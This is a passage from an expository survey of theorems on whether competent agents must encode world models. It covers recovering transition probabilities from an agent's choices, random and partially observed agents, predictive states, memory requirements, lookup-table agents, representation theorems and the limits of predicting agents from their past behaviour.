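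Lu and colleagues tried this on a simulated grid with 20 states and five actions. Each of ten agents explored the grid at random for 4,000 steps, estimated the transition probabilities and planned with them. With an allowed failure rate of 0.1, 46% of the tested transitions were certified at 25 attempts, 29% at 100 and 25% at 400. With an allowed failure rate of 0.01, these shares fell to 26%, 7% and 3%. As attempts increased, the estimates for certified transitions became more accurate, while the error for uncertified ones stayed high.

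The next experiment used a maze with 625 states, with a key and a door placed where the transitions had passed and a pen and paper where they had not. The agent reliably fetched the key and reached the door, but on the way to the pen and paper it kept walking into walls and going round in circles.

The errors on the grid are low partly because the procedure removes many of the bad estimates by comparing them with the truth. A transition passes only if its true probability lies within the limits set by the agent's choices, and the estimate comes from the same choices. The maze is better evidence that certification is related to performance, though Lu and colleagues chose where to put the objects after seeing which transitions had passed. In both experiments the agents planned with an explicit model, so neither shows whether an agent without one would acquire accurate pieces of a model.

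### Why the test needs to know the answer

The procedure requires the true probability, or a good estimate of it, so an observer can't use the procedure to learn how the door works. She can still use it, for example, to check in a simulator which parts of the environment an agent understands before using the agent elsewhere.

The agent's choices can't replace this information. A robot might be wrongly convinced that the door opens on 60% of pushes. It would prefer 12 openings to 11 or 13, and its answers would be fully consistent. An observer who trusted it would estimate p at 12.5/21, or about 0.60. Only someone who knew something about the door could tell that the robot was wrong.

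Lu and colleagues prove a lower bound on such errors. Suppose an agent falls short of the best possible success rate by more than a fraction c on a goal that takes at most n steps. Suppose an observer nevertheless adopts a model in which the agent falls short by no more than d, where d is smaller than c. If the model's error at each step is at most e, then no policy's chance of success in the model can differ from its true chance by more than ne. The agent's chance has to look better than it is, or the best policy's chance has to look worse, by enough to close the gap. If the best true success rate is B, this requires

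e > (c − d)B/((2 − d)n).

For example, suppose the best policy achieves a ten-step goal 60% of the time and the agent achieves it less than half as often. A model in which the agent's failure rate is only 0.1 must be wrong about some action by more than 0.24/19, or about 0.013. The robot that believes the probability is 60% is wrong by 0.25, so the actual error can be far larger than the guaranteed minimum. The proof also covers only goals settled within n steps, so it excludes "eventually" goals with no time limit.

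### Must every agent be a specialist?

Lu and colleagues also argue for certifying agents piece by piece, based on their proof that an imperfect deterministic policy without memory fails badly on some long goals. But the proof holds only if the robot makes the same mistake every time. A robot with a memory could notice that the door opens less often than the hatch and change its choice. If it achieved 90% of the best success rate on each of the first two repetitions and chose correctly after that, its overall success rate would be 81% of the best possible, however long the goal was. The proof also assumes that a robot handles a goal the same way within a longer goal as on its own, but a goal-conditioned policy could treat the two differently.

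Richens and colleagues allow the agent to use its history and require competence only up to a fixed depth, so the proof doesn't rule out imperfect agents that meet the conditions of their theorem. The case that real agents are specialists rests more on the size of the world. An agent that can visit only a small part of its environment will know some transitions well and others hardly at all.

### Modelling only what an agent can do

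One way to choose in advance which parts to model is to start from what the agent can do. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* considers actions such as "pick up the red block", each with an intended result. An affordance is a combination of state and action whose actual result is close enough to the intended one. Picking up the block is an affordance when the robot's hand is beside it, but not when the hand is across the room, because the grasp would miss. The partial model makes predictions only for affordances.

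The main theorem uses the threshold goals of Richens and colleagues, but lets the agent fail badly on a few of them. Its absolute regret on a goal may exceed some limit z with probability at most q, where q is below one half. The observer records the agent's choice at every threshold and finds the switch point that disagrees with the fewest choices, so a few stray mistakes hardly move it. With 100 attempts, z = 0.1 and q = 0.05, mistakes within the limit can put the recovered probability off by 0.055. The chance that larger failures add another 0.05 is at most about 3% in either direction.

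This argument assumes that the failures are independent, which rules out some of the most worrying cases. In a test with 20 pushes, the robot that believes the door opens 60% of the time gives the wrong answer at all five thresholds from 7 to 11 because of that one mistaken belief. If the failures were independent and each had a 5% chance, all five would occur together about three times in ten million.

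The paper also shows what a planner gains from a partial model. Suppose a task requires one particular sequence of five actions. A robot that picks among 20 actions at random needs 20⁵, or 3.2 million, attempts on average. If it considers only four actions and they include the right ones, it needs 4⁵, or 1,024. If any action it needs is missing, it never succeeds. A modified method also tries the other actions sometimes and adjusts how often it does so. In this example, it needs at most about 36,000 attempts when the four actions are enough, and it can still succeed when they aren't.

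The experiments used a simulated robot arm that had to move blocks close together. The planner's model was a large language model (a network trained to predict text) that predicted the result of each action from a written description. In the full version, the planner could consider any action. In the partial version, the language model first listed the possible actions, following written rules, for example that a block can be moved only if nothing is on top of it.

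With three blocks, the full version found no reward within its limit of four simulated searches and never finished the task within ten steps. The partial version found a reward after 2.75 searches on average and finished in five steps. It made 43 calls to the language model, about as many as the full version's 40, because listing the actions also takes calls. With a perfect list of actions, the planner needed 16 calls and two steps. Average reward rose from 0.79 to 1.56 with five blocks and from −0.84 to 0.21 with seven.

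These averages come from only four runs each, and with seven blocks the partial version's results varied widely. The experiments support the claim that a restricted model helps a planner, but they don't test the theorem, because nobody tried to recover a model from the robot's choices.

### What remains in dispute

The partial view accepts the mathematics of the necessity theorems. If a robot can choose well between six and seven openings, and between seven and eight, its policy determines the door's probability to within a few percentage points. Grimm similarly shows that the set of adequate models shrinks as the demands grow. An agent that had to get the values right for every policy and every goal would need the true model.

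The view denies that competence has to include all those demands. According to Nayebi, no theorem can force an agent to distinguish internal states that its goals never test. The affordance theorem makes this explicit by limiting its conclusion to actions that work as intended. Grimm goes further, since the parcel robot's model is inaccurate even for the lift it uses every day. The model is wrong about every floor at which the lift might stop, yet the robot still chooses perfectly between the lift and the stairs.

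A model that covers only what the current task depends on can fail when the goals change. The parcel robot's model was adequate until someone needed medicine on floor 3, and nobody could have predicted that failure from its success with parcels. An agent that will face unfamiliar goals therefore has a reason to model more than its present tasks require. How much more depends on which goals are likely to come up and whether the agent will have time to learn when they do.

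## Whether the results hold with hidden states, random choices and average success

The theorem about long goals covers agents that see the whole state, never choose at random and never fall too far short on any goal. Few real agents meet all these conditions. A robot can't see the latch inside a door, many learning algorithms produce policies that choose at random, and most systems fail completely at something. Cifuentes and Nayebi extend the theorem to less ideal agents. Allowing random choices requires little more than longer goals and more questions. If the agent only has to succeed on average, the conclusion depends heavily on which tasks are included. Hidden states are the most difficult case, because the agent must either pursue goals without being able to see whether it has achieved them, or place explicit bets on what it will observe.

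### Agents that choose at random

In the goals from the proof, the robot's first action commits it to one of two alternatives: that at most k of the next N pushes open the door, or that more than k do. Suppose the robot decides by tossing a coin. Exactly one alternative will come true, so the robot chooses correctly half the time, whatever the probability p that a push works. No policy can succeed more than 100% of the time, so the robot's relative regret is at most one half. But an observer learns nothing about the door from the coin toss. An agent that may choose at random can therefore keep its relative regret to one half while knowing nothing about the door, whereas Richens and colleagues could allow a deterministic agent any relative regret below 1.

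Cifuentes proves that an observer can still recover p at any failure rate below one half. A robot that picks the more likely alternative no more than half the time succeeds at most half the time. For a robot with failure rate d, that success rate is too low when the more likely alternative has a probability above 1/(2(1 − d)), so the robot must pick that alternative more often than the other.

Suppose p is 0.35, N is 20 and d is 0.2, which makes the limit 0.625. The probability of more than 5 successes is 0.755, so the robot must usually push first when k is 5. The probability of at most 8 successes is 0.762, so it must usually wait when k is 8. At thresholds 6 and 7, the better alternative has a probability of 0.583 and 0.601 respectively. Both are below the limit, so the robot may favour either alternative. The observer takes the highest threshold at which the robot pushes at least as often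 as it waits. That threshold is 5, 6 or 7, so she estimates p at 0.25, 0.30 or 0.35. A deterministic robot with the same failure rate would have to switch at exactly 7.

The general bound uses L = ln[2(1 − d)/(1 − 2d)], and is

error ≤ √(2p(1 − p)L/N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N.

In the example, the bound is 0.149 + 0.033 + 0.050, or about 0.23, compared with 0.12 for a deterministic robot. Both bounds are loose, since the three possible estimates are off by at most 0.10. Every term shrinks as N grows, and L rises only slowly as d approaches one half. Even when d is 0.45, the bound is 0.025 for goals with 2,000 pushes.

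The observer also has to repeat her tests if the robot chooses at random, because it may act differently each time she sets the same goal. One trial per goal is enough for a deterministic robot. To estimate within five percentage points how often a random one pushes, she has to set the same goal about 400 times.

Cifuentes compares this with testing whether a number is prime, where a well-known randomized test uses simpler facts about numbers than the deterministic one does. An agent can similarly make up for some missing knowledge by choosing at random, but it still needs some knowledge to keep its failure rate below one half.

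### Goals with only two sequences

For deterministic agents, Cifuentes replaces the counts with bets on runs, like those in the experiment by Richens and colleagues. The robot chooses between r successes in a row and N failures in a row.

With p = 0.35 and N = 20, an optimal robot prefers eight successes to 20 failures but prefers 20 failures to nine successes, which places p between 0.346 and 0.365. If p is very small, the robot prefers 20 failures even to a single success. This shows that p is below about 0.11, and the observer estimates it as zero.

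Cifuentes proves that the error is at most 2 ln(N + 1)/N for an optimal robot. For a deterministic robot with any fixed failure rate below one half, the error still shrinks in proportion to log(N)/N, but the proof uses goals about three times as deep. Mistakes add little to the error because each extra success multiplies the probability of the run by p. A robot with a fixed relative shortfall can therefore switch at most a fixed number of steps too early or too late, however long the runs are.

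Despite the faster rate, the guarantee for an optimal robot is only 0.30 with 20 attempts, and for p = 0.35 it becomes tighter than that of Richens and colleagues only after about 800 attempts. With that many attempts, the robot has almost no chance of achieving either alternative. Even with 20, it would succeed about twice in ten thousand tries, so nobody could check its competence by watching how often it succeeds.

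### Success on average

Nayebi requires only low average regret over the questions that count successes, and weights every combination of state, action, next state and threshold equally. The agent may choose at random.

The proof starts from the formula for an agent that picks the worse of two options with probability w. If one alternative has a probability of 1/2 + m and the other 1/2 − m, the relative regret is

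w × 4m/(1 + 2m).

When the margin m is 0.3, a regret of 0.03 means the robot picks the worse option 4% of the time. When m is 0.01, the same regret allows it to do so about 77% of the time.

The observer adds up the robot's probabilities of pushing first at all the thresholds, subtracts one half and divides by N, instead of looking for a single switch point. In the example with 20 pushes, an optimal robot pushes first at seven thresholds, from 0 to 6, so she estimates p at 6.5/20 = 0.325. One complete failure changes the sum by at most 1 and the estimate by at most 0.05.

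Nayebi proves that the average error in the recovered probabilities is at most the sum of two main parts. The first shrinks like 1/√N. The second is roughly the average regret, and longer goals don't reduce it.

The robot that wrongly believes the door opens on 60% of pushes shows why the second part remains. With 20 pushes, it chooses wrongly at thresholds 7 to 11, and its average regret for this transition is 0.18. As the goals get longer, the regret for almost all its wrong choices gets close to 1. These choices occur at a quarter of the thresholds, so its average regret approaches 0.25, which equals the error in its belief.

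So average regret on these questions almost directly measures the model's error. This makes the theorem robust, but it also makes its premise very close to its conclusion. The objection that the probe goals assume what they are meant to prove is therefore stronger here. Low average regret over ordinary tasks would not be enough, because if the threshold questions made up 1% of a robot's tasks, it could get all of them wrong and still have an average regret of no more than 0.01.

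The theorem helps explain how Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models from agents that completely failed some goals, since those agents had low average regret. However, their experiment used bets on runs instead of counts.

### Why counterfactuals remain out of reach

Neither success on average nor perfect success removes the limit that Nayebi found for exact transition functions. After a push fails, an observer still can't tell whether a kick would have worked at that moment. The robot can take only one action at a time, so no goal depends on the answer, and a robot can be optimal for every goal without knowing it. If chance plays no part in the outcomes, the problem disappears, because the transition function also settles what the other action would have done.

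### Robots that can't see the door

Cifuentes's extension to hidden states relies on the fact that an agent can move at random after its first action and still do as well as possible on the goals that count successes. Even a robot that observes the same thing in every state can do this. Its first action therefore reveals as much about p as if it could see which state it was in, and the bound for random choices still applies.

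Random choice matters more when states are hidden. In an example from Cifuentes, an agent has to take one action in one state and a different action in the next, but the two states look alike. A deterministic agent without memory repeats the same action forever and never gets through both states, while an agent that picks actions at random eventually does with probability 1.

The result is odd because the goals refer to states that the robot can't see. It can achieve a goal without finding out that it has. It also couldn't learn p by watching, since nothing it observes depends on p. Its designers would have to give it p, or someone would have to tell it after its attempts whether it had succeeded, so that it could estimate p. The theorem shows that an agent needs this information to succeed at these goals, but not that an agent in such an environment could acquire it.

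If the goals refer to observations instead, recovery can fail completely. When every state looks the same, whether the robot achieves such a goal depends only on its actions. The best policy is the same for every transition function, so an observer can't infer any of the probabilities from it. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for delay might also make the theorem false, because moving at random would no longer be optimal.

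Cifuentes leaves open which transitions an observer can recover in general from observation-based goals. Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* gives a partial answer for environments that can be reset. Resets let an observer recreate a particular history and test the agent from there as often as she likes. Goyal and Yadav prove that an agent that is optimal for a rich enough set of goals must implicitly encode a model that predicts its observations. If the observer also accepts histories that lead to nearly the same belief state, the error grows by a small, bounded amount, but she needs exponentially fewer samples. Resets are easy in a simulator or a game but impossible in a real setting such as a hospital.

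### Describing a state by its predictions

When states are hidden, it is more reasonable to look for a model that predicts observations, because different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations. Researchers describe such a model with tests. A test specifies a sequence of actions and what the agent should observe, such as "push twice, and the door opens both times". According to *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009), someone who knew the probability of every test would know everything about the system's state. A predictive state lists the probabilities of a few core tests, chosen so that we can calculate every other test's probability from them.

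Take the loose doors, which open on 60% of pushes, and the stiff ones, which open on 10%. If the robot believes with probability b that its door is loose, the next push works with probability

x = 0.6b + 0.1(1 − b).

The next two pushes both work with probability 0.36b + 0.01(1 − b). As *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (2021) explains, a test's probability is always an average of this kind, weighted by the belief state. Written in terms of x, the probability of two successes is 0.7x − 0.06. After one failed push, x is 0.254, so the chance of two successes is 0.118. A robot that tracked only x could predict everything as well as one that tracked b, without representing two kinds of door.

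In a linear predictive state, the probability of every other test is a weighted sum of the core tests' probabilities. That is true here once we add a core test that always succeeds. Suppose a system has k tests whose probabilities are linearly independent across histories, and every other test's probabilities are weighted sums of those. *Predictive State Representations* (2012) proves that k core tests are enough for any such system. Some of these systems cannot be described by any model with finitely many hidden states.

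### Bets on observations

Nayebi asks whether a competent agent must have a predictive state. Each task is a bet in which the agent predicts whether a test will succeed, carries out the prescribed actions and wins if it was right. Low average regret means that the agent rarely bets on the wrong side when the probability of success is far from one half.

These bets don't reveal the probabilities, even if the agent is optimal. Suppose that in one building 60% of doors open on every push and the rest never open, while in another building the split is 90% to 10%. All the doors look alike. Before its first push, an optimal robot in either building bets that its door will open, that it will open three times out of three, and that it won't open once and then stay shut. It makes the same bets in both buildings on every test, so an observer can't tell 60% from 90%. Counting successes over 20 pushes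 solved this problem in the fully visible environment because each push was a separate trial, but here all 20 pushes on one door have the same result.

The observer can solve the problem by offering an alternative with a known probability, like the hatch that the engineers could set. Nayebi uses ten lotteries, with chances of winning of 5%, 15%, 25% and so on to 95%. For each one, the robot chooses between the lottery and a bet that the test will succeed. After one failed push on a door that may be loose or stiff, the next push works with probability 0.254, so an optimal robot chooses the bet over the first three lotteries and takes the lottery in the other seven cases. The observer divides three by ten and estimates the probability at 0.30.

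For K lotteries and an average relative regret of r, the mean squared error of such estimates is at most

2r + 1/(4K²).

With ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, this is 0.02 + 0.0025 = 0.0225, or a typical error of up to 0.15. To guarantee a typical error of at most 0.05, the agent's average regret would have to be about 0.001, even with a hundred lotteries.

The bound limits the squared error because small errors cause the robot very little regret. If it estimates the probability as 0.40 instead of 0.254, it makes the wrong choice only against the 35% lottery, and its average regret is 0.027. If it estimates 0.60, its error is a little more than twice as large, but it makes three wrong choices, some with high regret, and its average regret rises to 0.125.

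These estimates apply to one history at a time. To predict the robot's observations further ahead without new bets, the observer needs to know how the predictive state changes after each action and observation. Nayebi shows how to recover that rule when the predictive state is linear. After several different histories, the observer also has the robot bet on longer tests, each made of one action, one observation and then a core test. She then solves the resulting linear equations, much as an observer can solve for transition probabilities from action values. The theorem requires very low average regret for this, below about 0.001 for the loose and stiff doors with "opens" and "stays shut" as the core tests and histories of two successes and two failures.

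All these results replace ordinary tasks with forecasting. The agent's announcement has no effect on the environment, and the task prescribes every action that follows. Nayebi argues that this loses nothing, because any agent could privately commit to one of two plans before acting. But a robot that opens doors well may still be bad at betting on random outcomes, and the theorems don't apply to a robot that fails these bets. The tasks must also include some tests that will probably succeed and some that will probably fail. Otherwise a robot that always gave the same answer could have low regret.

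### What an agent has to remember

The bets also lead to a theorem about memory. Suppose a robot's door looks the same whether it is loose or stiff, but the robot has pushed it so often that the record leaves almost no doubt which it is. The robot then has to bet on whether at least one of the next two pushes will work, which has a probability of 0.84 for a loose door and 0.19 for a stiff one. If the robot's memory is in the same state after both kinds of record, it must bet the same way in both cases, or with the same probabilities, so it can't be right about both.

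Nayebi turns this into a lower limit on regret. The robot's probabilities of betting wrongly after the two histories add up to 1, so they average one half. If both probabilities are at least m away from one half, on opposite sides, each wrong bet costs at least 4m/(1 + 2m). Suppose the memory merges two such histories in a share s of the cases in the evaluation. The average regret is then at least

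s × 2m/(1 + 2m).

If a robot's memory merges histories that call for opposite bets with a margin of 0.3 in 20% of cases, its average regret is at least 0.2 × 0.75/2 = 0.075. If its average regret is 0.01, its memory can merge such histories in at most 2.7% of cases.

Wentworth's memory argument requires an optimal regulator with the smallest adequate memory. Nayebi's theorem allows mistakes and any amount of extra memory, but it requires the memory to make fewer distinctions. The memory has to separate two histories only if they call for confident and opposite bets on some test in the evaluation. If a push has a 60% chance of working after one history and a 95% chance after another, a robot that faces only this fair bet can treat the two histories alike. As with Wentworth's three lights, the theorem doesn't require the memory to contain any probabilities.

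Nayebi gets further results by adding structure to the tasks. If the tests fall into separate groups, a robot with low overall regret must keep the necessary distinctions within each group. Nayebi calls this informational modularity, but the theorem doesn't show that the memory has separate parts. The theorem is also weak for small groups, since the 2.7% limit becomes 27% for a group containing a tenth of the tests.

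Another result concerns an agent whose circumstances change, for example between normal operation and an emergency. If the change reverses the right bet on enough tests, the agent's memory must track which circumstances it is in. Nayebi compares the variables that track this to functional components of emotion, but states that the theorem is about how an agent is organised, not what it feels. Finally, if two agents' regret approaches zero on the same tests and neither memory makes unnecessary distinctions, both memories must make the same distinctions, although they may encode them differently.

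### Agents that have to find out where they are

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* considers an agent that enters one of several environments at the start of each episode without being told which. The agent can see the state and knows its goal, but it has to work out from experience how the environment responds to its actions. In the theorem about domain shifts, the agent instead receives a description of what has changed.

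The main theorem concerns a state that every nearly optimal policy has a good chance of reaching and in which the right action in one environment is wrong in another. If the agent is close enough to optimal in both environments, its memory on reaching that state must usually differ between them. Suppose the right action is worth 0.5 more than the wrong one, every nearly optimal policy reaches the state after five steps, g is 0.9, and the agent loses at most 0.05 in either environment. It then takes the wrong action at most 0.05/(0.9⁵ × 0.5) = 17% of the time in each environment. An observer who could read its memory and knew what to look for could therefore identify the environment at least 83% of the time if both were equally common.

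The experiments used a simulated corridor that ends in a fork. The agent has to reach the end of either the upper or the lower arm. In half the episodes, the effects of the actions "up" and "down" are swapped. An agent without a memory succeeded only 19% of the time. It could have succeeded half the time by always committing to an arm, but it hesitated at the fork because its training was contradictory. Agents with a memory succeeded between 75% and 88% of the time. A memoryless agent that was given the identity of its environment always succeeded. One type of network with a memory succeeded only 78% of the time even with that information, so its failures were probably due to training difficulties.

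A simple classifier then predicted from the agents' internal activity whether the actions were swapped. On the first visit to the fork, it did no better than chance, because nothing in the corridor shows whether they were swapped. After an agent had tried an arm and come back, the classifier was right 97% to 100% of the time for the agents with a memory and half the time for the one without.

The experiment is consistent with the general idea but isn't an instance of the theorem. The theorem compares the agent with the best policy for each environment, which goes the right way at once. On its first visit to the fork, an agent behaves the same way in both environments, so in at least one of them it chooses wrongly at least half the time. No agent can meet the theorem's conditions in this corridor, because that loss is more than the theorem allows. An agent could meet them if the corridor had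 an earlier bend where it could find out what "up" does with little loss.

This limits what the theorem implies about agents that learn during use. The theorem covers an agent that can identify its environment early and with little loss, since time spent finding out counts against it. Such an agent doesn't need to know in advance where it is, but its experience must leave a trace in its memory before the decision that depends on it. The trace can be as small as one bit, which is enough in the corridor if the policy already includes the right response to each case. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that has to learn an unfamiliar environment through long practice.

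A second theorem in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* does recover transition probabilities from memory. It assumes that the memory is enough to estimate the action values for a set of one-step goals, such as being in a particular state next. If those estimates are accurate to within 0.02 and the goals cover every distinction of interest, some decoder can recover the transition probabilities to within 0.04, in a measure of error based on those goals. But the action value for such a goal is itself a transition probability, so the theorem assumes that the memory already holds almost everything the decoder extracts. The paper doesn't prove that an agent that succeeds at other goals must have this information in memory.

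## Whether a model recoverable from behaviour is a model the agent has

An observer who recovers the door's 0.35 from a robot's choices has learned something about the door, but what she has learned about the robot is less clear. It might be possible to work out the number from the robot's policy even though nothing inside the robot resembles it. The robot might instead store the number in a form it could use for other tasks, and it might also use the stored number when it chooses what to do.

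### How far the theorems reach

Most of the theorems concern only what the policy determines. These include the results about causal models and transition functions, and their extensions to random choices and average success. Richens and colleagues write that they prove the policy encodes a world model, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)".

They also give a reason to look for the model inside the agent. A network computes its policy from its internal activity, so anything the policy encodes must be in that activity too. But on any one occasion, the activity only has to determine one choice. A robot given the goal with 20 pushes and a threshold of 7 can act correctly if its activity encodes only the answer "wait". The 0.35 comes from its answers to many thresholds, and a separate rule could produce each answer.

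The theorems about memory come closer to showing that an agent stores something. Wentworth's regulator and Nayebi's agent must both remember certain distinctions, but neither has to store probabilities.

None of the theorems proves that an agent chooses its actions by consulting a world model. The integral controller comes closest, because its setting both copies the weather's effect and drives the heater, but that setting is much less than a world model.

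### A robot that looks up its answers

Suppose an engineer who knows all about the door writes a lookup table giving the right action for every goal and every history, and builds a robot that follows it. For the goals with 20 pushes, the table has "push" at thresholds 0 to 6 and "wait" from 7 onwards, so an observer can recover 0.35 from the robot's choices. Yet the robot never predicts anything or compares actions. A misprint in one line would change only that choice, whereas a planner with a wrong probability for the door would make related mistakes in many tasks.

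Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, used a similar machine to argue that behaviour alone can't show whether something is intelligent. The machine holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a store of all the sensible conversations that fit into an hour. Block argues that intelligence depends on how a system processes information internally. On this view, two systems could behave identically, and would do so in any other circumstances, even though only one of them was intelligent.

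In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami replied that Block's machine does lack intelligence, but because of the nature of its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. This reply is harder to apply to the robot, because the robot's stored "push" opens a door as well as any other push, whereas it is debatable whether a machine that recites stored sentences is really talking.

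The table shows that an agent doesn't necessarily plan with a model just because its policy determines one. This is consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, because the table's answers do determine the model.

The proof uses much less than the full table, which answers the objection that nobody could build such a table because the number of possible histories grows far too fast. With 20 states and five actions, it needs only the robot's first action for each of about 40,000 goals. At one bit per goal, that takes five kilobytes. Cifuentes showed that after that first action the robot can move at random and still do as well as possible at these goals. So a robot with only this table and a source of random numbers could pass the whole test from which the observer recovers the model, although it would be hopeless at most other tasks.

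Another answer is that something had to know the environment to fill in the table. If the engineer had tossed a coin for each of the 20 thresholds, she would have got them all right about once in a million attempts, and those thresholds cover only one of 2,000 transition probabilities. So information about the door must have reached the table somehow.

But the robot may have only the engineer's answers, not the knowledge she used to work them out. And the process that fills in the table need not use a transition function. The Q-learner that practised each goal separately learned the right answers without estimating how often a single push works.

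### Whether limits on memory and time force an agent to use a model

A robot that is short of memory has a reason to store something more compact than a table. Its 20 answers for the door are always a run of "push" followed by a run of "wait", so it can replace them with the number 7, the threshold at which they change. The observer's estimate of the door's probability is 7 out of 20, which means the robot stores that estimate when it compresses its answers.

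Storing a model instead of a table saves more space as the variety of goals grows. The table needs new lines for bets on runs, for goals with 50 pushes and for every other kind of goal. A robot that stores 2,000 sufficiently accurate probabilities can work out all of these answers from the same numbers. This is the best reason to expect a general agent to store a model and use it.

However, limits on computing time can have the opposite effect. The robot that planned ten steps ahead by sampling outcomes had to consider about ten trillion branches, while a robot with a stored answer only has to look it up. An agent that has plenty of memory but must act quickly does better if it stores answers to the tasks it meets often. It could work them out once with a model and then discard the model.

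Training also does not necessarily find the most compact solution, and a network could compress its answers in a form that is useless for any other task. Memory limits therefore make a stored model more likely in an agent with many goals, but researchers have to look inside a particular network to find out whether it has one.

### Beliefs that fit an agent's choices

Economists and philosophers have long inferred beliefs from choices. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage proved a representation theorem, which shows that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if she maximised expected utility under some set of probabilities. Suppose a robot can choose between a bet that pays a coin if its next push opens the door and a lottery ticket that could win the same coin. It prefers the bet to any ticket with less than a 60% chance of winning, and prefers any ticket with a higher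 chance to the bet. If its other preferences also satisfy Savage's axioms, it acts as if it believed that the door opens on 60% of pushes. The theorem does not require this probability to be accurate, and the door actually opens on 35% of pushes.

Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, prove a theorem of this kind for causal beliefs. Their decision maker ranks interventions, including conditional ones such as "if lamp X is dark, turn on lamp Y". If her ranking satisfies five axioms, it is consistent with maximising expected utility under some causal model. The axioms exclude causal loops and any uncertainty about the equations that link the variables, so she is uncertain only about outside factors.

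Halpern and Piermont infer what an agent thinks an intervention leads to by looking for an additional intervention that makes no difference to her. Suppose lamps X and Y are both dark, and she wins a coin if Y lights up. If she is indifferent between turning on X and turning on both lamps, she must think that turning on X will light Y. If she prefers to turn on both, she must think that turning on X alone would leave Y dark.

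This method fails if she doesn't care about Y. She will then be indifferent whatever she believes, so several causal models will fit her choices. Halpern and Piermont prove that her choices determine the model in every context that matters to her only if, after each intervention, every other variable has exactly one value that she would see no point in setting by hand.

Richens and colleagues object that theorems of this sort don't show anything about what an agent has learned. A robot doesn't need to know anything to act at random, yet it may be possible to assign a model and a utility function even to a robot that does. For example, its behaviour is optimal under a model in which all actions have the same effect.

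Philosophers also doubt whether the beliefs recovered from behaviour are the agent's own. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, points out that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. Suppose one robot stores 0.35 for "opens" and 0.65 for "stays shut", and weighs its possible winnings by these numbers. A second robot stores the squares, 0.1225 and 0.4225, and takes square roots before doing the same calculation. The second robot's numbers don't add up to 1, but the two robots always make the same choices.

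Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that representation theorems can't characterise degrees of belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, the beliefs these theorems derive need not be the agent's actual ones, but inference to the best explanation seems to favour treating them as real. That inference is reasonable for someone who chooses consistently among many varied gambles, but poor for the robot that acts at random, because a random-number generator explains its behaviour better.

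### An agent that is competent by its own model

Richens and colleagues can adapt their theorem so that it also recovers an agent's beliefs. The original theorem requires the agent's chance of success in the real environment to be at least 1 − d times the best achievable chance. The adapted version keeps this requirement but calculates both chances from the agent's own model. The proof still works, and the observer's procedure now returns the agent's model to within the same error bound, however inaccurate that model is.

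With 20 pushes in the goal, the robot that wrongly believes the door opens on 60% of pushes first waits at a threshold of 12, so the observer estimates 12/20 = 0.60. Her calculation is the same in both versions, but her conclusion depends on what she assumes. If she assumes that the robot is competent in the real environment, she wrongly concludes that the door opens 60% of the time. If she assumes only that it acts well by its own model, she correctly concludes that the robot believes the door opens 60% of the time.

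As before, she needs independent evidence about the door, such as her own pushes, to find out whether the robot's belief is true.

The adapted theorem requires less of the agent than Savage's. The observer needs to know only the agent's preferred action for each goal, not how it ranks the others, and the agent can plan imperfectly. But the theorem assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't support the claim that competent agents need one. A lookup table whose answers changed at 12 would also fit the assumption, although it would believe in the 60% only in the sense that it acts accordingly.

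### How to find beliefs in any successful regulator

In Virgo and colleagues' theorem about regulators, the observer decides what the agent is trying to do. The agent and its environment are deterministic, and each has a set of states. At every step, the agent's state determines its action, the environment responds and produces a sensor reading, and the agent's state changes in response to the reading.

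Suppose one of two doors has a faulty latch and a robot has to guard that door. The robot has three states: checking, guarding left and guarding right. While checking, it tries the left latch. If the latch slips, the robot guards the left door from then on, and if the latch holds, it guards the right one. An observer can attribute beliefs to the robot as follows:

1. She decides which combinations of robot and environment count as good. Here she accepts guarding the faulty door, and checking whichever latch is faulty. That makes four good combinations.
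2. She finds a set of good combinations that the system never leaves once it is inside. All four together form such a set.
3. For each state of the robot, she lists the states of the environment that occur with it in this set, and treats the list as the robot's belief. While checking, the robot believes that either latch could be faulty. While guarding left, it believes that the left one is.

These beliefs also change sensibly. When the left latch holds, only a faulty right latch remains possible, and the robot believes exactly that once it is guarding right. Virgo and colleagues prove more generally that if the system never leaves the set, each new belief includes every possibility that the old belief and the new reading leave open. It may include others, because the agent is allowed to forget. The agent also always believes that its goal is being met.

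The beliefs can be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its belief about the world never changes, however complicated the world is. The pump that sends well water through the wine cellar every day is similar. An observer can say that it believes the weather could be anything, but this adds nothing to a description of the pump. Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with each new clue. The robot with the faulty latch is much simpler than a detective, but its beliefs also change with evidence.

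The observer chooses where the agent ends and the environment begins, what the agent is trying to do, and which set of good combinations to use. The set that contains only "guarding left, left latch faulty" also meets the requirements, because the robot stays there for ever. With this set, the robot has the same belief as before when it guards the left door, but no coherent belief while checking, because the set pairs no environment state with checking. Virgo and colleagues conclude that a model belongs to the observer as much as to the system, though the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real.

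The observer must also already know how the environment works, or she can't tell what each combination leads to. The theorem therefore gives her no way to learn about the environment from the agent. It shows that a regulator can count as having an accurate model, but not that it must.

### What past behaviour leaves open

Even if an agent has a model and acts on it, its behaviour in familiar conditions may not show what it will do in new ones. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that an AI system maximises expected utility under a causal model, and that the model is accurate about the effects of the system's decisions in the environment where an observer has watched it. They then work out which decisions the observer can rule out in a new environment.

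In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Blood pressure is within a certain range in 40% of patients. Treatment A helps all of these patients and B helps half of them. Each treatment helps a third of the other patients. Overall, A helps 60% of patients and B helps 40%, so the AI chooses A.

The AI then has to treat people who also take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure into the range. The AI already knows the results for the 40% who would have been in the range anyway. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond once the drug has changed their blood pressure. The AI's model contains some answer, but we can't infer it from the AI's past choices. Those choices are consistent with the AI believing that A now helps any share of patients from 40% to 100%, and that B helps any share from 20% to 80%.

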